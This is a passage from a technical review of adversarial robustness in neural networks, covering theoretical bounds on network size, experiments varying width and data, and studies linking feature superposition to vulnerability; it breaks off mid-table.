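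The best-known prediction in "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. The paper speculates that a good robust model for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust models of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. This assumes an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 input values. But the paper also cites an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size already in use. It warns that a low-dimensional surface can act as if it had a higher dimension, so 40 may be too low.

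Bubeck and Sellke prove that distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one, does not avoid the law. If only s of a large network's p weights are non-zero, the bound is about √(nd/s), with only a logarithmic dependence on p. Stopping training before the network starts to fit noise could avoid the law.

Later work has mostly extended the law. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies the problem without the isoperimetry assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers models with several outputs, such as ten-class classifiers, and training examples that depend on one another. The law also assumes that the weights are not enormous. Some limit on their size is necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with a very unusual activation function in which a single huge parameter can encode a fit to most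 of the data. They left the two-layer case open, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies that case.

### When a robust classifier must be more complicated

The bounds so far concern training images. To be robust on new images, a network has to represent a rule that works everywhere, which may be far more complicated than the rule an ordinary classifier uses. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs two problems where it is.

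In one of them, every feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. Consider linear classifiers that add up some number of features and predict the sign of the sum:

| Features added up | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13% |
| 40,000 | over 99.99% | about 0% |

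With 40,000 features, the sum is typically about 800 in the right direction, and the attacker can move it by 20,000. Random noise of the same size barely matters, because it mostly cancels out in the sum. A classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and is over 99.99% accurate with or without it.

So the trade-off here is steep if only linear classifiers are allowed, but not if any classifier is allowed. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier can avoid the trade-off. Someone who tries only classifiers that are too simple might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

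Rounding adds very little, so Nakkiran gave another problem in which the gap is exponential. As in Prach and Lampert's problem, random bits determine the label, and an extra feature reveals it unless the attacker erases that feature. Here the function g from the bits to the label is so complicated that any algorithm needs exponential time to predict the label noticeably better than chance. A robust classifier has to compute g, so the obstacle remains even with unlimited data.

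Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that g could instead be hard only for networks of a certain size. This idea has a little experimental support. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that image classifiers biased towards more complex functions tended to be more robust to PGD and three other gradient-based attacks. Against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores, a stronger bias towards simple functions could still help. The evidence is weak because gradient-based attacks alone often overstate robustness.

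### Exponential size for linearly separable classes

Li, Jin and colleagues used a similar construction to prove a bound on network size. In a small version, each input has 11 values. The first ten can each be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) grid points. An arbitrary rule assigns each grid point to one of two classes. The last value is slightly above 0.5 for one class and slightly below for the other.

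A flat boundary at 0.5 in the last value classifies every clean input correctly, and an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly perfect linear classifier from a moderate number of examples. Any two grid points differ by at least 0.2 in some value, so the classes are r-separated with r = 0.1. But an attacker can set the last value to exactly 0.5, and the network then has to encode the rule for all 9.8 million grid points.

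A family of networks that can represent every possible rule must have a VC dimension of at least the number of grid points. Even if the networks may get 10% of the points wrong, the VC dimension must be at least a twentieth of that number. Some rules therefore require a very large network. The minimum number of weights is of order

(1/(2r))^((d − 1)/6)

and any smaller network has a robust test error above some fixed constant. The bound holds for every attack radius below r, however small, because the last value can be as close to 0.5 as needed. It also holds for any other type of model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters.

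In the small example, the formula gives only about 15 weights, so it does not meaningfully constrain the network's size. With the dimension and separation of CIFAR-10, it gives about 10³⁴⁵ weights.

Training accuracy is much easier to achieve because a training set contains a limited number of points. In the small example, about 550,000 weights (Nd) can fit 50,000 training inputs robustly, but those inputs cover at most 0.5% of the grid. On the rest, the network does no better than chance under attack, as in the problem of Prach and Lampert. Robust test accuracy here requires both a network large enough to represent the rule and enough data to learn it.

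Li, Jin and colleagues conjecture that the low robust test accuracy seen in practice comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than from poor training algorithms. Their theorem shows that this is possible but gives little reason to think it is true of photographs, because the proof depends on labelling rules with no pattern. If the class depended only on whether the first value was above 0.5, a robust classifier on the same grid would need only a few weights.

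They also considered data on a k-dimensional manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The network size that suffices is then exponential in k rather than d, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. This upper bound covers only attacks that stay on the surface, but an attacker who can change every colour value will usually leave it.

A network on such a surface may still need exponential size in k, since the lower bound is of order

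(2r · √(d/k))^(−k/2)

But this requires the quantity in brackets to be below 1. With the CIFAR-10 values of r and d, that only happens when k is above 138. For a lower intrinsic dimension, such as the estimate of 40 for ImageNet, the bound is less than one weight.

### When more parameters make things worse

Proof that a robust network needs a minimum size does not imply that larger networks are more robust. Hassani and Javanmard derived the exact robust test error of a simple model and found that adding parameters often increased this error.

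The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is a linear function of the input plus noise. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so adversarial training adjusts only the N weights of the output layer. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The analysis lets N, n (the number of training examples) and d (the input dimension) grow together in fixed proportions. Simulations with just 100 dimensions and 300 examples closely matched the formula.

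Without an attacker, the test error peaks when the network's width N equals n and is lowest for an infinitely wide network. With ε = 1, the robust error first rises as the network gets wider, peaks at some width above N = n, and then falls, but it never gets below the error of a model that always predicts zero. This attack is strong because it can change the output of the true linear function by 1, which is that output's standard deviation. Width can also hurt under a weak attack. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 training examples per input dimension, the robust error rises over the entire range of widths.

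This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which applies only to models that fit the training data more closely than the noise allows. A small model can have a low Lipschitz constant if it doesn't fit the noise. Hassani and Javanmard point out that fitting the training data exactly may not be desirable for robustness. When robustness is measured on new data, the law may not cover the best model.

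The exponential bounds are also compatible with this result, because they depend on complicated rules. Here the true function is linear and needs only d weights, so the extra units in a wider network have nothing useful to represent. They can fit noise instead, and adversarial training does not prevent this. The random first layer also limits the result, since a real network can use extra width to learn better features.

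### A particular network on natural images

Li, Jin and colleagues proved that even when two classes are well separated and a small network can tell them apart, sometimes no network of moderate size can do so robustly. This worst-case bound rules out a general guarantee, so any argument that a small robust network exists for CIFAR-10 has to use a more specific property of images than their separation.

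The bounds are much less informative about particular networks. For example, none shows whether a ResNet-18 is large enough for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget. The lower bounds apply to the hardest of a huge set of possible labellings, or to data with far more label noise than CIFAR-10 has. The upper bounds use networks designed by hand around the data, which may be very different from a ResNet-18, and training may never find them.

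Robust training accuracy gives more direct evidence of capacity. Yang and colleagues' network, for example, fitted most of its training images robustly. A small network with low robust training accuracy might lack the capacity to fit the images robustly, or training might have failed to find a solution that the network can represent. Low robust accuracy on test images is harder to interpret, because a lack of training data can also cause it. Gao and colleagues noted that, in practice, adding capacity reduces the robust training loss much more than it improves robustness on new images. Measuring how much of the loss is due to size requires training networks of different sizes on the same data.

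## Experiments that vary network size

Researchers can measure how much accuracy and robustness a small network loses by training networks of several sizes on the same data. In the experiments below, the smallest networks do badly even on their training images, while large ones can fit those images almost perfectly. Past a moderate size, though, widening a network further does little to improve its robustness on new images unless the training set also grows.

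### Early experiments with digits and photographs

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues started with a small MNIST network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden units, and trained each network against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The smallest networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the networks' limited capacity, which forces them to give up clean accuracy to gain any robustness. Larger networks had lower training loss under attack. A network with 16 times the starting widths reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack.

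For CIFAR-10, they compared a plain residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Plain | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the plain network and 7.9 in the wide one, so the extra width cut the loss by about 40%. Robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher in the wide network. With the extra width, natural error fell from 20.6% to 12.7% but boundary error rose from 35.7% to 41.5%, so most of the gain in clean accuracy disappeared under attack.

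A wider network also couldn't make up for a weak training method. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same two networks against a one-step attack, both had 0% accuracy under PGD.

### Does a robust network need more capacity when classes are close?

Mądry and colleagues explained the need for capacity with a drawing of a boundary that has to bend around boxes. If this explanation is right, networks should need more capacity as the classes get closer together relative to the attack budget. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) examined this idea in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, using a geometric example and altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

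In the geometric example, one class lies on a small sphere and the other on a larger sphere around it. A ReLU network has a decision boundary made of flat pieces, like the surface of a cut gem, and this surface has to fit into the gap between the spheres. An attacker narrows the gap from both sides. Ding and colleagues cite a theorem that a symmetric shape with flat faces, fitting between two spheres in n dimensions, has at least

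e^(n / (2R²))

faces, where R is the outer radius divided by the inner one.

In 100 dimensions, a boundary between radii of 1 and 3 needs at least 259 faces. If the attacker can move every point by a distance of 0.5, the boundary has to fit between radii of 1.5 and 2.5, and the minimum rises to about 66 million.

However, the number of faces is a poor measure of network size. A network can approximate the square of each coordinate with 13 straight pieces, add up the 100 results and compare the sum with a threshold. Such a network has about 1,400 hidden units and separates the two spheres even under attack, although its boundary has an enormous number of faces. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a robust network has to be large, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

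For MNIST, Ding and colleagues made one variant by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, and others by smoothing the digits so that their edges became progressively greyer. People can still read the digits in all of them. Each network trained and took its test on the same variant, with the usual budget of 0.3. Ordinary training gave between 98.5% and 99.3% clean accuracy on every variant. Robust accuracy after adversarial training, under a 40-step PGD attack, varied much more and depended on width:

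| MNIST variant | One-eighth width | Full width | Four times full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 94.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Original | 87.1% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Smoothing level 3 | 75.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Smoothing level 5 | 66.2% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Smoothing level 6 | 59.3% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Smoothing level 8 | 71.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The full-width network has the same layer sizes as Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network. Going from one-eighth to full width gained 3.6 points on the rounded digits, 8.0 on the originals and 28.3 at smoothing level 6, but the gain fell to 11.4 points at level 8. Small networks can therefore be nearly as robust as large ones on some versions of what people would call the same task, and far less robust on others. Widening the network beyond full width brought little or no improvement on most variants.

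Smoothing brings the classes closer together, so these results fit the idea that small distances require more capacity, but distance can't be the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the rounded and the original digits until the average distance between classes matched that of a smoothed variant, then trained full-width networks on all three. At a matched distance of 7.12 (a Euclidean measure based on nearest neighbours), robust accuracy was 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the originals and 98.6% on the rounded ones.

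The rounded digits should stay easy because, even after the loss of contrast, their pixels take only two values, which are 0.82 apart. The attacker can move each value by up to 0.3, so the two ranges don't overlap, and a network can undo the attack by checking whether each pixel is above 0.5. On smoothed digits, many pixels have intermediate values, and no threshold recovers all of them. The average distance between classes doesn't distinguish these two cases.

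The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned something close to this rule. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so each acted as a threshold on one pixel. When they built thresholds into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also depends on the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes, Ding and colleagues measured 92.7% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 81.2% after adversarial training, a loss of 11.5 points. When they replaced the pictures with black-and-white outlines, which contain less information, ordinary training reached only 88.3%, but adversarial training reached 87.2%, a loss of 1.1 points. Robust accuracy on the outlines was 86.6% after adversarial training.

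### Wider networks can fit more and generalise worse

Ding and colleagues also trained residual networks of three widths on CIFAR-10. The narrowest has about 25,000 parameters, the middle one about 370,000 and the widest about 6 million. They measured robust accuracy with a ten-step PGD attack at the usual budget:

| | Narrowest | Middle | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 84.4% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
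| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 57.1% | 78.4% | 85.4% |
| Robust accuracy on training images | 32.4% | 50.4% | 90.3% |
| Robust accuracy on test images | 35.0% | 45.5% | 43.2% |

Adversarial training lowers the smallest network's clean accuracy by 27.3 points, compared with 14.1 for the middle network and 9.6 for the widest. The smallest network also does no better on its training images than on new ones, so more images of the same kind would be unlikely to help it much. Either it can't represent a better robust classifier or training fails to find one.

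The widest network classifies 90.3% of its training images correctly under attack, 40 points more than the middle network, but it is slightly less robust on test images. Of the test images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, the narrowest network still classifies 61% correctly under attack, the middle one 58% and the widest 51%.

Part of that decline may come from which images are counted, because a better classifier also gets difficult images right, and those probably lie close to a boundary. But this can't explain why robust accuracy itself fell between the middle and the widest network, since that drop means the widest network lost more robustly classified images than it gained.

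A drop of 2.3 points in a single comparison could be due to chance, but Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison on 14 versions of CIFAR-10 with different levels of saturation. Higher saturation pushes colour values towards 0 or 1. At level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. The original images count as level 2. The widest network was less robust on test images than the middle one on all seven versions up to level 3, and more robust on all seven from level 4 upwards.

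Extra width therefore helped where saturation had already made the images easier to defend. At level 8, the middle network robustly fitted 95.0% of its training images, so it had enough capacity for them, and almost all of its test errors were on clean images. The widest network made fewer of these errors, as wider networks usually do. On the original images, the extra capacity mostly improved the fit to the training set.

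All these accuracies come from weak attacks on networks trained for a fixed number of steps. A different stopping point could change which width looks best. Ding and colleagues regard their results as only partial support for a link between class distance and capacity.

Prach and Lampert found a similar gap between fitting and generalising in networks whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. The robustness of such networks can be guaranteed mathematically, so the measured robustness doesn't depend on the choice of attack. After 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, an eight-layer network without convolutions classified almost all of them correctly, with a guarantee against any change of Euclidean length up to 1, but it did much worse on test images. A length of 1 is about seven times the usual radius for such networks, though still too short to cover the usual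 CIFAR-10 budget.

They also varied the amount of data while holding total training effort constant. Each doubling of the training set raised guaranteed robust accuracy on test images by about five points. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

In another experiment, Prach and Lampert kept the architecture fixed and changed the loss. With one loss, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy, and with another, it reached 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy at the usual small radius. The architecture therefore does not by itself prevent good clean accuracy, but it is still unknown whether a single network with this architecture can do fairly well on both measures.

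### Size, data and compute together

If wide networks fail because they memorise a small training set, they should become useful again with fresh images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters in this setting. The smallest had the same depth and width as the widest CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues. The study trained the networks on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generative models, using almost every image only once instead of repeating 50,000 photographs. The runs covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

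The study fitted the test loss with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities are fitted. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With a fixed dataset, a larger network reduces only the first term, so further increases in size eventually bring little improvement.

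Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a fixed amount of compute, doubling the network size means halving the data. According to the fit, extra compute should be split almost evenly between the two when the synthetic images are good. With ten times the compute, the network should be 3.0 times as large and trained on 3.3 times as many images. With the poorest images, the predicted best split was closer to 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the images, because more data of that quality helps less.

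By this measure, the previous record model was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same compute, the study's 79-million-parameter network, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, with 93.11% clean accuracy. The larger network's size was a disadvantage only because it left less compute for training on more images.

According to the fit, a network of half the ideal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more compute, which means training on about 2.2 times as many images, though the penalty grows as the network shrinks further. The clean and robust accuracy of a small network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much it was trained. Giving every network the same data and number of steps can make a small network look more limited than it is.

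With a larger budget, a network trained on 500 million images in the study reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best model in Bunzel's comparison has 1.6 points higher robust accuracy and about the same clean accuracy. Both are far better than Mądry and colleagues' wide network, but the improvement came from more data, better training and larger networks together, so it can't be credited to size alone.

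The fit also implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images, close to the study's estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion.

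I would trust the recommended split between size and data much more than this forecast, because the study tested the split by training new networks, which beat the old record. The predicted ceiling depends on a formula that assumes some fixed loss will always remain. Two versions of the formula put that loss at 0.48 and 0.52. A third method extends the trend in the best results without this assumption. For the same synthetic images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 from the two versions of the formula.

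Leaving out the attacked images that the study classed as invalid raises its best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the study looked for invalid images only among the model's mistakes, so leaving them out could only raise the score.

### Size without adversarial training

Larger networks may also be more robust without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 pretrained vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They measured the share of images that a model first classified correctly but misclassified after the images were altered. When they fitted this failure rate to model size and dataset size together, ten times the parameters lowered it by 12.5 percentage points, and ten times the data by 0.5.

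The six kinds of test were random changes of colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks laid over the image, inserted objects, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic renditions of the same objects. None was a worst-case attack. No test used the model's gradients to search for the most damaging change, and none had a perturbation budget. Ordinary networks can do well on random changes and still have almost no accuracy under PGD, so these results provide little evidence about the robustness that adversarial training aims for.

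The comparison also mixes size with other differences between models. For the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained without labels on 142 million selected images, the fitted formula predicts a failure rate of about 20%, but the measured rate was 10.3%. The four DINOv2 models make a cleaner comparison because they share a dataset. They range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust.

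Training can matter more than size even on these tests. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, one of the smallest and most vulnerable models in the collection, for three more epochs with masks on half the images. Its accuracy on masked images then came close to that of people. The network already had enough capacity to reach that accuracy, though the improvement didn't carry over to masks in new colours.

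Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that appends a short, optimised string to the text. On film-review classification, the attack almost always fooled a model with 7.6 million parameters, but fooled one with 12 billion less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more compute to become robust.

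### Capacity, optimisation and features

An experiment that varies network size can prove that a network is large enough, but a failure doesn't prove that the network is too small, because the training may have caused it. Comparing widths doesn't separate these two causes, because a wider network can represent more functions and is often also easier to train.

In the MNIST experiments, Ding and colleagues' smallest network had 4 and 8 filters and 128 hidden units, twice as many of each as Mądry and colleagues' starting network. With the same perturbation budget of 0.3, it reached 97.0% clean and 87.1% robust accuracy. If networks of that size were among those that collapsed in 2017, the collapse was a failure of training. If only the starting network collapsed, a single doubling separates a useless classifier from a fairly good one, and even the starting network might do better with another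 training method. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* makes this argument about small networks in general.

The number of filters in use is similarly ambiguous. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, so a first layer of 4 could in principle have been enough. The other 28 may still have helped at the start of training, because a larger set of random filters is more likely to include some that training can turn into good thresholds. None of these experiments tested this, for instance by training a smaller network without the idle filters from scratch.

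Widening a residual network adds dimensions to its last layer as well as filters to the earlier ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, the last layer has 64 dimensions in the plain network and 640 in the wide one. Both have plenty of room for ten class centres, but the many other features may have to overlap more in the plain network.

The accuracies in these experiments can't distinguish that effect from a general gain in capacity. Telling them apart would require measuring how feature overlap changes with width, or controlling the number of features directly while holding the rest of the task fixed.

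## Experiments on features that share dimensions

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of them must overlap, so changing one feature also affects others. In small artificial networks, experimenters can control the number of features and read each feature's direction from the weights. More overlap in these networks generally goes with greater vulnerability to attack. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Adversarial training seems to reduce the number of features in some networks and increase it in others. In a vision transformer, giving the classes enough dimensions to stop crowding one another barely improved accuracy under attack.

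### A toy model with more features than dimensions

Most of this work builds on a model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each input x is a list of m features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into n numbers, with n smaller than m, and then tries to reconstruct it:

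h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b holds one learned constant per feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x̂ and x. Column i of W, written w_i, is the direction in which the model stores feature i. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖w_i‖² · x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) · x_j + b_i

where the sum runs over all the other features j. This sum is the interference. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but n dimensions have room for only n such directions.

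The smallest case stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension, with W = (1, −1). For the input (0.7, 0), h is 0.7 and Wᵀh is (0.7, −0.7). The ReLU removes the negative value, which leaves the correct output, (0.7, 0). For the input (0.7, 0.5), h is 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features. With a sparsity of 0.9, both features are active on only 1% of inputs, so this error is rare.

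The ReLU is essential here. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the two features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Sparsity therefore determines how much overlap is worthwhile. If most features are active at once, the interference is constant, and the model does better to store about n features without overlap and leave out the rest. If features are rarely active together, it can store many more than n, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition.

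### How small changes add up

Consider a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, whose directions all have length 1 and overlap as little as possible. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. It has at most 20 non-zero eigenvalues, and they sum to 100, so the squares of its 10,000 entries must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The 100 diagonal entries contribute 100 to this total. That leaves 400 for the other 9,900 entries, so the typical overlap is about 0.2 in size.

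Overlaps of this size do little harm on ordinary sparse inputs. One fully active feature adds at most 0.2 to the output of any other, which a constant of b = −0.2 cancels.

Suppose every feature starts at zero and an attacker changes 99 features other than feature 1 by 0.05 each. The attacker raises the features whose overlap with feature 1 is positive and lowers the others. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the output for feature 1, for a total of 0.99. Subtracting 0.2 leaves an output of 0.79, although feature 1 is still zero.

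The size of this effect depends on how the budget is measured. If the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.05, changing feature 1 directly would add only 0.05 to its output, so attacking through the other features is about 20 times as effective. But the 99 changes together have a Euclidean length of 0.5, and a change of that length to feature 1 alone would add 0.5, so under a Euclidean budget the overlap only doubles the effect. The toy experiments mostly use Euclidean budgets, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget limits each colour value separately.

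Unlike in this model, someone attacking an image classifier changes colour values and usually can't set the features one by one. But an image classifier has many layers, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the damage can accumulate, because false feature values in one layer become inputs to the next.

### Sparsity, overlap and vulnerability

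Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying the share of features active at a time from 100% to 10%. They measured superposition as the sum of all squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. Stored features have a length of about 1, so this is roughly the number of stored features per dimension.

Their attack added a little noise to the input and then took one gradient step, with a Euclidean length 10% that of the average input. They compared the damage to each model with the damage to the one whose features were always active, which has no superposition. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. With another attack, which Elhage and colleagues had designed to target one output at a time, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

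The one exception to the rise was a drop in vulnerability at the point where models stored their features in opposed pairs, like the two features in one dimension above. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this drop. A possible reason is that each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, and that overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes much of its effect when the partner is inactive.

They then trained models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary models. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. The robust models were often less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

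Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they found, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so give an attacker fewer ways to change the output. A more serious problem is that a model with one feature per dimension stores only about 20 of its 100 features. An attacker can do little to the outputs for the other 80, but those outputs are also of little use, so some of the model's robustness comes from doing less of the task.

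They also looked for superposition in ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with Euclidean budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its layers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed at a time, the reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because many overlapping features should be harder for an autoencoder to separate.

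However, the error can also be low because the activations vary in fewer ways, whether or not the features overlap. The paper's layer widths, 256 to 2,048, don't match those of a ResNet-18, whose stages have 64 to 512 channels.

In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while PGD-attacked images activated 351. Images from a one-step attack activated only 128. An attack that works through interference would activate many extra features, as PGD did, but an autoencoder may also need more features to represent any activations unlike those it was trained on.

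### Which features adversarial training removes

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the same toy model to examine what the robust models lose. It counts a feature as dropped if its direction has a length below 0.01. When all features had the same range of values, adversarially trained models dropped more of them than ordinary models at each of four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90. These levels come from the range where the effect appears. At a sparsity of 0.7 or lower, both kinds of model dropped most features, and at 0.98 or higher, both kept all of them.

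In another experiment, the data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, the ordinary models dropped none.

The two multipliers nearly guarantee this result. This version of the data keeps only random values above S, so at a sparsity of 0.9 an active strong feature has a value between 5.4 and 6. About three strong features are active at once, which gives the input an average length of about 9 and the attacker a budget of about 0.9. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can move it by more than four times its maximum value. If the model ignores the feature, the squared error rises by at most 0.04. The experiment confirms that adversarial training can drop features that are small compared with the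 attack, but it provides little evidence about features of moderate strength.

The further claim that the dropped features had the most harmful overlap is harder to assess. The paper's formula for the interference matrix, WWᵀ, compares the 20 hidden dimensions with one another, but comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. A feature whose direction has almost no length barely interferes with anything. Even with the right matrix, rescaling that direction to length 1 before measuring the overlap, as the paper does, may mostly magnify noise. The count of dropped features doesn't depend on this calculation.

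### Do attacks follow the overlap between classes?

Classes can also share dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used each class's output weights as its direction. The experimenter can then read the directions and their overlaps directly from the last layer, without an autoencoder. The work first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

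The experiments start with an artificial task in which each class has its own group of inputs and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes a score for each class. The experimenter can recalculate the correct class after an attack, so an attack that changes the correct class doesn't count as a success.

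The attack that most increases class B's lead over class A within a Euclidean budget changes the inputs in proportion to W_eᵀ(w_B − w_A), where W_e compresses the inputs and w_A and w_B are the output weights for the two classes. It also changes inputs belonging to other classes if their directions overlap with w_B − w_A.

PGD's attacks closely matched this formula, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. This isn't surprising in a linear network, because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of B's lead over A. Square Attack is a better test because it uses no gradients. In the largest setting, with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, its attacks had a cosine of 0.55 with the formula, compared with about zero for random directions.

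Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension. These are the robust accuracies with a budget of 0.2:

| Width of the narrow layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any budget tested. Adding classes makes the task harder even without overlap, because the two largest sums tend to be closer together. But crowding clearly reduces robustness in this task too. Ten classes in five dimensions are far more robust than eight classes in two dimensions, at 87.2% and 11.1%, which the number of classes alone can't explain.

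The overlap also helps explain why one attack can fool several networks. Networks trained from different starting points arranged their classes differently when inputs were active independently, and an attack on one network fooled another 5% of the time. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

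### A vision transformer with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues predicted that, for real images, the overlap between classes would determine how an attack changes the scores of uninvolved classes. They expected this pattern to be clearer when the classes have fewer dimensions to share, and networks trained from different random seeds to develop similar overlaps.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the first prediction. Let class A's direction be (1, 0) and class B's be (0, 1). An attack from A to B moves the features along (−1, 1). If class C's direction is (0.71, 0.71), between A and B, this movement leaves C's score unchanged. If C's direction is (0.71, −0.71), its score falls by the full length of the movement. Both arrangements use the same two dimensions, so the effect of an attack depends on more than the number of dimensions.

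The main test used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before its output and trained the whole network on clean images. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the changed pixels pushed each class's score. They then correlated these pushes with the ones predicted from the output weights, leaving out the original class and the class the attack led to. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 2/255, they found:

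| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation with predicted pattern | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
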